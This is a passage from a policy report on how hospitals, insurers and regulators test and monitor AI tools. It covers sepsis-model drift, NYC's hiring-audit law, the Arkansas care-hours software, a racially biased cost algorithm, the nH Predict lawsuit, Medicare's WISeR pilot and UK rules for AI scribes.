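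| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all for bias | Monitored most or all after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a group matters more for testing than a hospital's size does. A small hospital in a group can use the group's analysts, while an independent one has to find its own. Only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in groups, so their low testing rates apply to fewer hospitals than readers might infer from the table.

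Some hospitals do one check and skip the others. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that 47% of hospitals with predictive AI did all three checks on most or all of their models. A third did none of the checks that consistently.

Hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them than hospitals that use models from their record-software company, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This makes sense because a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. But hospitals that buy a model know the least about how it was made, and from 28 December federal rules will no longer require record-software companies to give them that information.

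Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves. About half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, usually through the chief information officer, who may not know what each department does. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested it for bias. The survey had no questions about how many patients a test included, what result would have been good enough, or what the hospital did afterwards. A hospital that once compared 50 alerts with patients' notes could truthfully count that as a test. The share of hospitals that have run a test like the invented hospital's silent trial is probably much lower than 71%.

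In the same survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, so each could leave the job to another.

Much less is known about whether hospitals check generative AI tools, such as scribes. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals with generative AI built into their record software rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and that 77% used some form of it. The American Hospital Association's questionnaire, the *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), asked whether hospitals had tested these tools for accuracy and bias. But the paper analysed only adoption, so its results can't show whether hospitals that use scribes check the notes.

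There seems to be no comparable national survey in Europe, but there is some evidence on what European hospitals can learn about a product before they test it themselves. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 AI products that developers could legally sell in Europe, and found none for 64 of them. Some developers may have had unpublished evidence, but a hospital would have had to ask for it.

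### Tests on the wrong patients

The American survey counts tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A group could therefore test a model at its largest hospital and report that every hospital in the group had tested it. That test might reveal little about how well the model works at the others. In Patel and colleagues' review, within one network of nine hospitals, the first Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.72 at two hospitals and 0.54, barely better than chance, at another.

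The second version also varied across the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, even though each had first tuned it to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, even with the software working correctly.

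The model did worst at Michigan and at Oregon Health & Science University, both specialist centres with very ill patients. More of their sepsis cases began after admission, and these are harder to predict than infections patients arrive with.

A test can also include the right patients but count the wrong thing. When Wong and colleagues counted each patient once, 13% to 26% of those flagged had sepsis at some point in their stay. When they treated every score as a separate prediction, sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of the high scores. Both calculations are correct. The first suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences if the software alerts her each time the score is high. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

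### What happens after launch?

A model that passes its first test can get worse when the patients change, staff start recording data differently, or a software update alters the model's inputs. Engineers call this drift, and it can be hard to tell from chance variation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites a model for diagnosing Covid-19 whose AUROC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. Depending on which weeks it checked, a hospital could have been too confident in the model or switched it off unnecessarily.

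Drift is sometimes obvious. When Covid-19 reached the United States in 2020, Epic's first sepsis model began to flag many patients whose fevers came from the virus. A separate 2021 study by Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% in the weeks around each hospital's first Covid case, although the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Michigan's committee for clinical AI switched the alerts off in April 2020, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues.

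This is one of the few published accounts of a hospital that noticed a fault in a live system and acted on it. Michigan had a committee with the power to stop the model, and nurses couldn't miss the fault. The invented hospital's rule would have been slower, because it requires action only after two months in a row of too many alerts. The rule should also set a daily limit on alerts to catch sudden jumps.

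A model that misses patients without anyone noticing is easier to leave running. Michigan evidently turned its alerts back on, because Wong and colleagues record that all four health systems used the original model for live alerts until they replaced it. Michigan's data on the replacement start in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their finding that the original missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Michigan may have had good reasons to keep the original, since the new version didn't exist until late 2022 and doctors may have thought a weak alert was better than none. But with a written threshold, someone would have had to make that argument and sign it.

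Incident reports are supposed to catch what routine monitoring misses. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals report deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to an FDA database. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Jessica Handley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that contain AI. The reviewers judged that AI might have contributed to the incident in 108 of them, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell.

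*More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 earlier reports. Of these, 82% involved problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images. Only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm. The invented hospital's late blood results were also a data problem.

The database is useful for visible faults, but it can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how often people use each device. It is especially likely to miss cases where software should have raised an alert but didn't. If a sepsis alert never fires, the nurse has no reason to suspect the software when the patient deteriorates, and the doctor records sepsis, not a device failure. The database also leaves out software that isn't classed as a device, such as the readmission score. The American Hospital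 Association has written that the existing rules for devices do not fully account for drift.

### The cost of checking, and the case for sharing it

Counting missed cases takes a lot of staff time. The hypothetical hospital admits 1,000 patients a month. If two clinicians each spent six minutes on every patient's records, they would need 200 hours a month in total. That is more than one full-time job, and about nine times as long as nurses spend answering the alerts.

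A computer can do the count almost for free using a definition based on laboratory results and prescriptions, as in Wong and colleagues' study. But their definition identifies sepsis only in patients for whom doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so the figures would leave out a patient whom both the alert and the doctors missed. The invented hospital could run the automatic count every month and have clinicians read only the records of patients who died or went to intensive care unexpectedly, which would miss some cases but few of the worst ones.

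Testing for bias takes time as well. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (2022), Jonathan Lu and colleagues at Stanford reported that their audits took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. Much of the difficulty was in getting the data and agreeing on who should decide what.

Few small hospitals have that much staff time to spare. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market-research company Black Book, large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety in 2026, compared with 2.3% for small hospitals (Advisory Board, 2025). Small hospitals also have smaller budgets, so the difference in money is greater than the percentages suggest.

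A small hospital sees too few patients to collect trial data quickly, and more money wouldn't change that. If it sees five sepsis cases a month, it needs five years to collect the 300 that the invented hospital requires for its trial. Twenty such hospitals working together would need three months.

In January 2026 more than 70 people, many from small hospitals and clinics, discussed these difficulties with the US government's advocate for small businesses. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), they asked for standard datasets for testing diagnostic tools, and for certification programmes so that they would not have to test every tool themselves. They also asked whether patient safety organisations, which already collect confidential reports from hospitals under a 2005 law, could monitor AI. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of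 Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) proposes the association's own network of hospitals for this role, since they already send it data on heart disease and stroke.

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by Nigam Shah of Stanford and colleagues, proposes laboratories that would test models for many hospitals and publish the results. Some Republican members of Congress objected that large hospitals and technology companies could be judging products that compete with their own. Developers could also tune their models to any dataset that a laboratory used repeatedly.

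But the most serious objection is that a central test can't replace a local one. Epic's sepsis model would have needed a different threshold at each of the four health systems even if a laboratory had certified it. Shah himself makes a similar point in a Stanford HAI article, where he argues that companies have a financial reason to "learn the model once and sell it 10 times", and that hospitals should share methods for training and testing models on their own data.

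Hospitals can share the work without giving up local results, as Wong and colleagues' study shows. Each of the four health systems analysed its own patients using the same definitions and measures. They shared no patient data, and the researchers combined only the results. A shared service could similarly supply small hospitals with the code and an analyst, then pool results from similar hospitals to get enough cases. Each hospital would still watch its own figures for signs that it differed from the rest. Certification would still help weed out models that don't work anywhere, provided that buyers didn't take it as proof that a model would work for them.

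### New York's mandatory audits

Hospitals test their models mostly by choice. The best-documented attempt to require testing by law concerns hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. Employers who break the law can be fined.

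The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.5.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audits in the law's first months. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, but could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human's conclusion, and each employer judges for itself whether this applies. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might use one but give more weight to a recruiter's opinion, or might be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this situation,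 in which an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. Thomas DiNapoli, the state comptroller, reviewed its first two years of work in an audit published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency relied mainly on complaints and received only two in that time. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right place.

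DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Better inspections should find more breaches, but they won't make a missing notice easier to interpret. A simpler remedy would be to require every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the law. A missing page would then be a breach, and the city could investigate false statements. Hospitals could similarly publish a list of their predictive models, with the date of each local test or the words "not tested".

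An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, so a hospital hiring nurses might post results from companies hiring sales staff. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the auditor can also leave out some of the past data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this. The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data quality and the groups covered among the law's problems. They run an auditing company, so they have seen many of these audits, but they also sell a product for producing them.

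The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can publish the ratio, notify applicants and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published ratio as evidence. An employer with a bad result therefore has a strong reason to decide that a recruiter's opinion outweighs the score, which would mean it never needed an audit.

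## Why have safeguards failed in decisions about care and coverage?

New York's hiring law relies on complaints from job applicants, who may not know that software scored them. People whose home care or insurance cover depends on software usually have more formal protection, because they can appeal and a nurse or doctor takes part in the decision. These protections failed in two well-documented American cases, one over home-care hours in Arkansas and the other over extra support for seriously ill patients. A court has yet to decide a third case, about rehabilitation cover. The fourth case is a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, whose records show long delays but not how many decisions were wrong.

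### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home a disabled or older person would get from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After that, a nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but software used the answers to put the person into one of about twenty groups, each with a fixed number of hours. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), the journalist Colin Lecher reported that weekly care fell from 56 hours to 32 for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed and use the toilet.

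The state reasonably wanted a consistent method, because nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs. The nurse's visit and the right to appeal were supposed to protect people from mistakes, but the nurse could no longer change the hours, even if she thought them dangerously low. People also had nothing specific to dispute on appeal, because the state's notices gave their new total without explaining how the software had reached it. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the notices were constitutionally inadequate.

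The coding errors came to light only because lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The company that turned the method into software had used a version that omitted diabetes-related problems. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The company's president told Lecher that the cerebral palsy fault was "an error on our part".

In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the system because officials hadn't properly notified the public of the change in method. He also blocked an attempt to bring it back through an emergency rule. The state moved to a different assessment in 2019. The rulings were about notice and procedure, so no court decided how many hours of care anyone needed.

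A test for each medical condition would probably have caught the coding errors:

> Before launch, a nurse and an analyst who did not write the software take five invented clients with each condition in the published method and work out by hand which group each client belongs in. The software must match their answer for every client. If it gets one wrong, the state keeps the old method until the developer has fixed the fault and the software has passed the whole test again.

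A random sample of real clients would be a weaker test. If 2% of clients have cerebral palsy, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

The test would have missed faults in the method itself. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case, told Lecher about an assessor who had recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee. Software that followed the method perfectly would still have misjudged that person's needs. The test also would not have shown whether 32 hours was enough for someone like Dobbs. The state could have found that out only by running the old and new methods side by side and sending a nurse to everyone facing a large cut.

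### Medical cost as a stand-in for need

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra nursing support and easier appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so software helps choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used commercial algorithm, using a large teaching hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone the algorithm scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

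The developer had left race out of the inputs, which looks like a safeguard against discrimination, and doctors could recommend patients whom the algorithm had ranked too low. The scores also accurately predicted the developer's chosen measure, each patient's medical costs over the next year. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but cost is a poor measure of need when some people get less care than others. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm ranked them as healthier than they were. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had had an equal chance of automatic referral, the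 Black share of those referred would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the bias, because the algorithm passed that test. The 2024 federal nondiscrimination rule might not have exposed it either, because the rule's specific duties depend on a tool's inputs, and this algorithm's inputs did not include race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had the scores, the inputs and the patients' later health records, a combination outsiders rarely get.

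The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer changed the algorithm's target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Optum, which sold the algorithm, said that its customers were meant to consider many things besides predicted cost. However, the hospital put the top 3% of patients forward on the score alone.

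The deployer could have found the same bias with a fairly simple comparison:

> Before using the algorithm, and every year afterwards, the hospital compares racial groups among patients whose scores are near the cut-off. It uses a measure of illness that the algorithm was not built to predict, such as the number of active chronic conditions. If one group has over 10% more conditions than another, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, the hospital stops referring patients by score until the developer has changed what the algorithm predicts.

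The actual gap was 26%, so the algorithm would have failed easily. But the comparison counts only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap is larger than the measured one, and a smaller bias could go unnoticed. The hospital would also still not know which patients benefit most from the extra support, since some very sick patients may gain little from it.

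### nH Predict and the end of rehabilitation cover

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. About half of the people it covers are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed sum for each member, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care.

nH Predict is a tool made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient who is recovering from, say, a broken hip with similar patients in the past, and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Whether insurers let that prediction decide when they stop paying is what the lawsuit is about.

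Medicare's rules contain several safeguards. A doctor or another suitably qualified professional has to review any denial on medical grounds, and patients can appeal. Since January 2024, insurers have also had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, including their medical history and doctors' recommendations. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that insurers may use software to help with these decisions. However, CMS said they can't end coverage solely because of a predicted length of stay, and they have to reassess the patient's condition first.

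The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that these safeguards had no real effect. According to a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, they claim the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny older people care. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT reported the same month that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. If that is right, a reviewer who disagreed with the tool would miss a target.

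UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the defendants deny nearly every allegation and maintain that they acted reasonably, lawfully and in good faith. They accept that the first plaintiff, Gene Lokken, went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that his plan didn't cover the care he received after it denied coverage. The parties still dispute whether the tool had anything to do with that denial.

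A US Senate subcommittee's majority staff found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare had denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The figures are stronger evidence than an allegation because they came from the insurer's own data. But they don't establish whether the nH Predict algorithm caused the increase, or how many of the extra denials were wrong.

The court has dismissed five of the seven claims and parts of the other two. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) reports that the dispute over documents centred on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan materials that clinicians would make coverage decisions. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of internal documents (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). Law360's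 *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include records of whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgment.

The latest dispute is over UnitedHealth's request to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The judge allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). When UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days after that ruling, the court had not certified a class, so the case still covered only the named plaintiffs. No court has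 ruled on whether nH Predict led to wrongful denials. Even if the families win, they might establish only that the company broke its contract, without establishing the tool's error rate.

If the allegations are true, the fault was pressure on reviewers to agree with the prediction. Doctors also tend to defer more to software when they see its answer first, so the requirement should deal with both:

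Before the software shows the predicted date, the reviewer reads the patient's current notes and records whether the patient still qualifies for care. Managers do not set targets for how often reviewers agree with the prediction. If the log shows that a reviewer saw the date first, the insurer keeps paying until a second clinician who has not seen it decides whether the patient still qualifies.

An insurer could meet this requirement and still press reviewers to shorten stays in general. The requirement would also not cover the timing of reviews, which the prediction may determine. A patient reviewed every three days has more chances to lose coverage than one reviewed every two weeks.

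### WISeR, Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

Traditional Medicare, unlike Medicare Advantage, has rarely made doctors ask for approval before treating someone. On 1 January 2026 CMS began to change that in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers 13 kinds of service that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections in the spine. In each state a private company uses AI to help review the requests. A doctor who doesn't ask in advance faces a review after treatment, before Medicare pays. WISeR excludes emergency care.

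The pilot has more safeguards on paper than any of the other cases. CMS states that all recommendations not to pay are "determined by appropriately licensed clinicians" (quoted in The Dispute Index, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026). According to a CMS fact sheet, appeal rights stay the same. The companies are supposed to make an initial decision within three days, and CMS scores them on timeliness and accuracy.

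CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a service. The share can be as high as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A company gets nothing for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal. By contrast, the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews whatever they decide, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS revised the payment method as late as 23 December 2025, shortly before the launch, according to the version history in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

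Patients faced delays in the first months. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every few months for a spinal injection. In February he arrived to find that he needed approval, and had to make the trip again. In a survey by their state association, Washington hospitals said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Only 16 hospitals responded, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, but government records also show long delays.

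EFF obtained those records by suing CMS. It released about 1,000 pages in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October. An index of the releases on EFF's website confirms that CMS sent requests for information or corrective-action plans to four of the six companies. Hanson gives the details:

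| Company and state | What CMS raised, February to March 2026 | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. | Took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes. |
| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. | The faults were technical and did not affect clinical review. |
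| Virtix Health, Washington | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of denials raised questions. | None in the released records. |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | The website for requests was not working a month after its planned opening. | None in the released records. |

In these letters, CMS demanded that companies explain or fix problems. The letters imposed no fines, although CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. They are evidence that the agency was checking. Most of the faults they describe were in the companies' letters and websites, and Hanson points out that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. The letter to Virtix comes closest to a concern about wrong decisions. EFF reports that the September records show Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, and that two companies together denied over 20,000. But a high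 denial rate doesn't prove error, because CMS chose the services believing that doctors were overusing them.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request automatically until it was. CMS still launched the pilot on the planned date. Automatic approval spared patients in Ohio from untested decisions, but it also left the pilot there without its main safeguard against needless procedures.

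CMS can point to evidence that WISeR reduces the use of these services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. The other targeted services fell by 22% in the pilot states and by 4% elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out didn't change significantly, so the pilot probably caused most of the difference. But the effect faded in the second three months, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the patients who didn't receive the targeted services would have benefited from them.

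CMS planned to let doctors skip prior authorization from July if it had approved at least 90% of their requests, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data on the pilot in June (Olsen (2026), *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the temporary spending law, which lasts until 11 December, let it continue.

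### What the Texas approval figures show

Human review seems to have made a large difference in Texas, where Cohere Health handles the requests. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians' review. That would mean clinicians approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not.

PYMNTS, citing Washington Post Intelligence, gives the same percentages but describes the 62% as approvals "on the first submission". A doctor's office can add a missing test result and try again. If that happened often, some of the 220 requests succeeded because the paperwork improved, and the reviewer may never have disagreed with the software.

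It may also be wrong to say that reviewers reversed the AI. Humata Health, which runs the reviews in Oklahoma, says its software can approve a request but never deny one, and passes everything else to a clinician. If Cohere's software works the same way, it made no recommendation on the 380 requests and left them for people to decide.

On any of these readings, a request that the software didn't approve still had a better than even chance of being approved by a reviewer. This is good evidence that the reviewers in Texas don't simply deny every request the software doesn't approve. Delay is still a worry, because more than a fifth of all requests needed a second review before the patient could have a treatment that Medicare agreed to cover.

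The percentages can't show whether the decisions were correct. Nobody has published an independent check of the 160 requests that remained unapproved, or of the 620 that the software approved immediately. Reviewers might have been too strict with the first group, and the software too lenient with the second. The figures also come from one company, and Virtix's reviewers in Washington may behave quite differently. Medicare Advantage insurers at least partly approve over 92% of requests, but this is of limited use as a comparison for Texas because Medicare Advantage requests cover a far wider range of care.

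An independent audit could answer the question:

Every month, clinicians with no financial link to the company review 300 of its denials and 300 of its approvals, chosen at random, without knowing which are which. If more than 15 of the sampled denials were wrong, CMS pays the company nothing for that month's denials and has other clinicians review all of them. CMS publishes the results for each company.

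If the auditors found 15 errors in 300 denials, the 95% interval for the true error rate would run from about 3% to 8%. WISeR already has audits and quality scores, so this audit would add independent reviewers, published results and a serious financial consequence. It would have caught any pattern of wrongful denials at Virtix, but not Genzeon's 459 unsent letters. Preventing delays like that requires a separate limit on waiting times. The audit would also have missed any patients whose doctors stopped offering a treatment to avoid the paperwork.

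### How the causes compare

| Cause | Arkansas | Cost algorithm | nH Predict | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Possibly: a fixed total for each group could ignore individual needs. | Yes. | Disputed: a typical stay is not the same as this patient's need. | Not known. |
| Coding error | Yes, for at least two conditions. | No. | None established. | Websites and letters failed. No fault established in the AI. |
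| Incentive to deny | The state pays part of the cost of care. | Weak: the programme was meant to save money by keeping people well. | The insurer keeps what it does not spend. | The companies receive a share of savings. |
| Pressure on reviewers | Nurses had no power to change the hours. | None reported. | Alleged. | Not known. |
| Weak appeals | The notices did not explain the result. | Patients did not know they had a score. | Few patients appeal, and they have little time. | Rights unchanged, but letters arrived late or not at all. |

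Different people need to check for each cause. A programmer can find a coding error by testing the software on a few dozen invented clients. Testing against the specification would not have exposed the flaw in the cost algorithm, because the algorithm did what its developer intended. Someone who understood the programme's purpose had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. Pressure on reviewers doesn't appear in the software, so an auditor has to look at staff targets and talk to the people who work under them.

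Clinician review helped least where the clinician had no power to change the decision. The Arkansas nurses could see that someone needed more help but could do nothing about it. The Texas case suggests that review can change many outcomes when clinicians have the power to approve. EFF has asked whether WISeR's reviewers have enough time and authority to disagree with the software. CMS could partly answer this by publishing, for each company, how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they approve.

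### Appeals and payment as safeguards

Few people use the right to appeal, which agencies and insurers often cite to defend an automated process. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the prior-authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Out of 1,000 denials, that makes 117 appeals and about 96 successes, while the other 883 denials got no second review.

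A four-fifths reversal rate on appeal doesn't mean that four-fifths of all denials are wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal can succeed because the doctor supplies a document that was missing the first time. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case make a similar inference when they allege an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. A random sample gives a better estimate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 13% of the requests in a random sample of denials by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had met Medicare's coverage rules.

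Patients in rehabilitation have particular trouble appealing. An insurer has to give only two days' notice before it stops paying for a stay, and the patient has to request a fast appeal by noon on the day before coverage ends. A 90-year-old with a broken leg may have about a day to find the form and a relative to help. Coverage ends on the stated date unless the patient wins, so a family that keeps appealing may have to pay for the stay. Even after a patient wins, the insurer can keep using the same prediction for everyone else and can send that patient a new notice later.

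Medicaid handles this better in one respect, because people who appeal quickly enough can usually keep their existing services until the hearing. The state may try to recover the cost if they lose. Extending that rule to rehabilitation would cost insurers more, and some patients would appeal just to stay longer, but it would also give insurers a reason to get the first decision right and settle appeals quickly.

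Financial incentives can weaken the other safeguards, as a calculation for WISeR shows. A company that earns the full 20% on a $1,000 procedure it wrongly denies receives $200 if the denial stands. If patients appeal and win as often as in Medicare Advantage, about one denial in ten is reversed, and the average payment falls to $181. EFF found that poor quality scores reduce the companies' payments by only 5% to 10%, and a 10% cut would leave $163. The cut applies to all of a company's savings payments, so a careful company would lose money from a bad score, but it could make up the loss by denying about 11% more requests.

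This doesn't show that any of the six companies denies care for money. Their reviewers are licensed clinicians with reputations to protect, CMS can withhold payments, and a company that wants to keep its contract has good reason to avoid scandal. CMS could argue that a company paid a flat fee for each review would have no reason to look hard for waste and might approve everything to save time. But CMS could combine the flat fee with a bonus based on the independent audit, in which wrongful denials and wrongful approvals would both count against the company.

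## How can requirements be written for models whose uses and versions keep changing?

A test on invented clients would have suited the Arkansas care software, which had one purpose and followed fixed rules. Most safety methods assume a product like that. The developer states an intended use, someone tests a particular version against it, and the result holds until the product changes. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is harder to test because people can use it in many ways its developer did not specify. The same model might draft a clinic letter, summarise years of social care records and book an appointment, and its developer may replace it several times a year.

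Hospitals and councils usually buy such a model inside another company's product. The invented hospital's AI scribe runs on a language model from a model developer. The scribe company, as the product developer, adds the recording software, the note templates and the written instructions for the model. The hospital is the deployer. A new model, a reworded instruction or a badly placed microphone can change what the notes contain, and the rheumatologist who signs them may not hear about any of it.

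### When is a scribe a medical device?

In Britain, whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on what its developer says it is for. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance published on 29 July, gives nine examples. A scribe is not a device if it only drafts notes for a clinician to review, or sorts what people said into a medication list or order form for the clinician to confirm. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a device, even if the suggestions are optional "insights" with a disclaimer. An ordinary summarising scribe also becomes a device if its developer markets it with the claim that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

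This test is based on a product's purpose, not on how dangerous it is. A scribe that records 15 milligrams as 50 can put a patient in hospital, but keeping notes is not a medical purpose. The MHRA recognises that developers can add features quickly, and expects them to reconsider a product's status every time they change it.

The trade body techUK welcomed the clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates were dismayed because the ruling relies on clinicians to judge products they aren't trained to assess. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians pointed out that suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a Class I device, the lowest-risk category, to join the NHS's supplier list.

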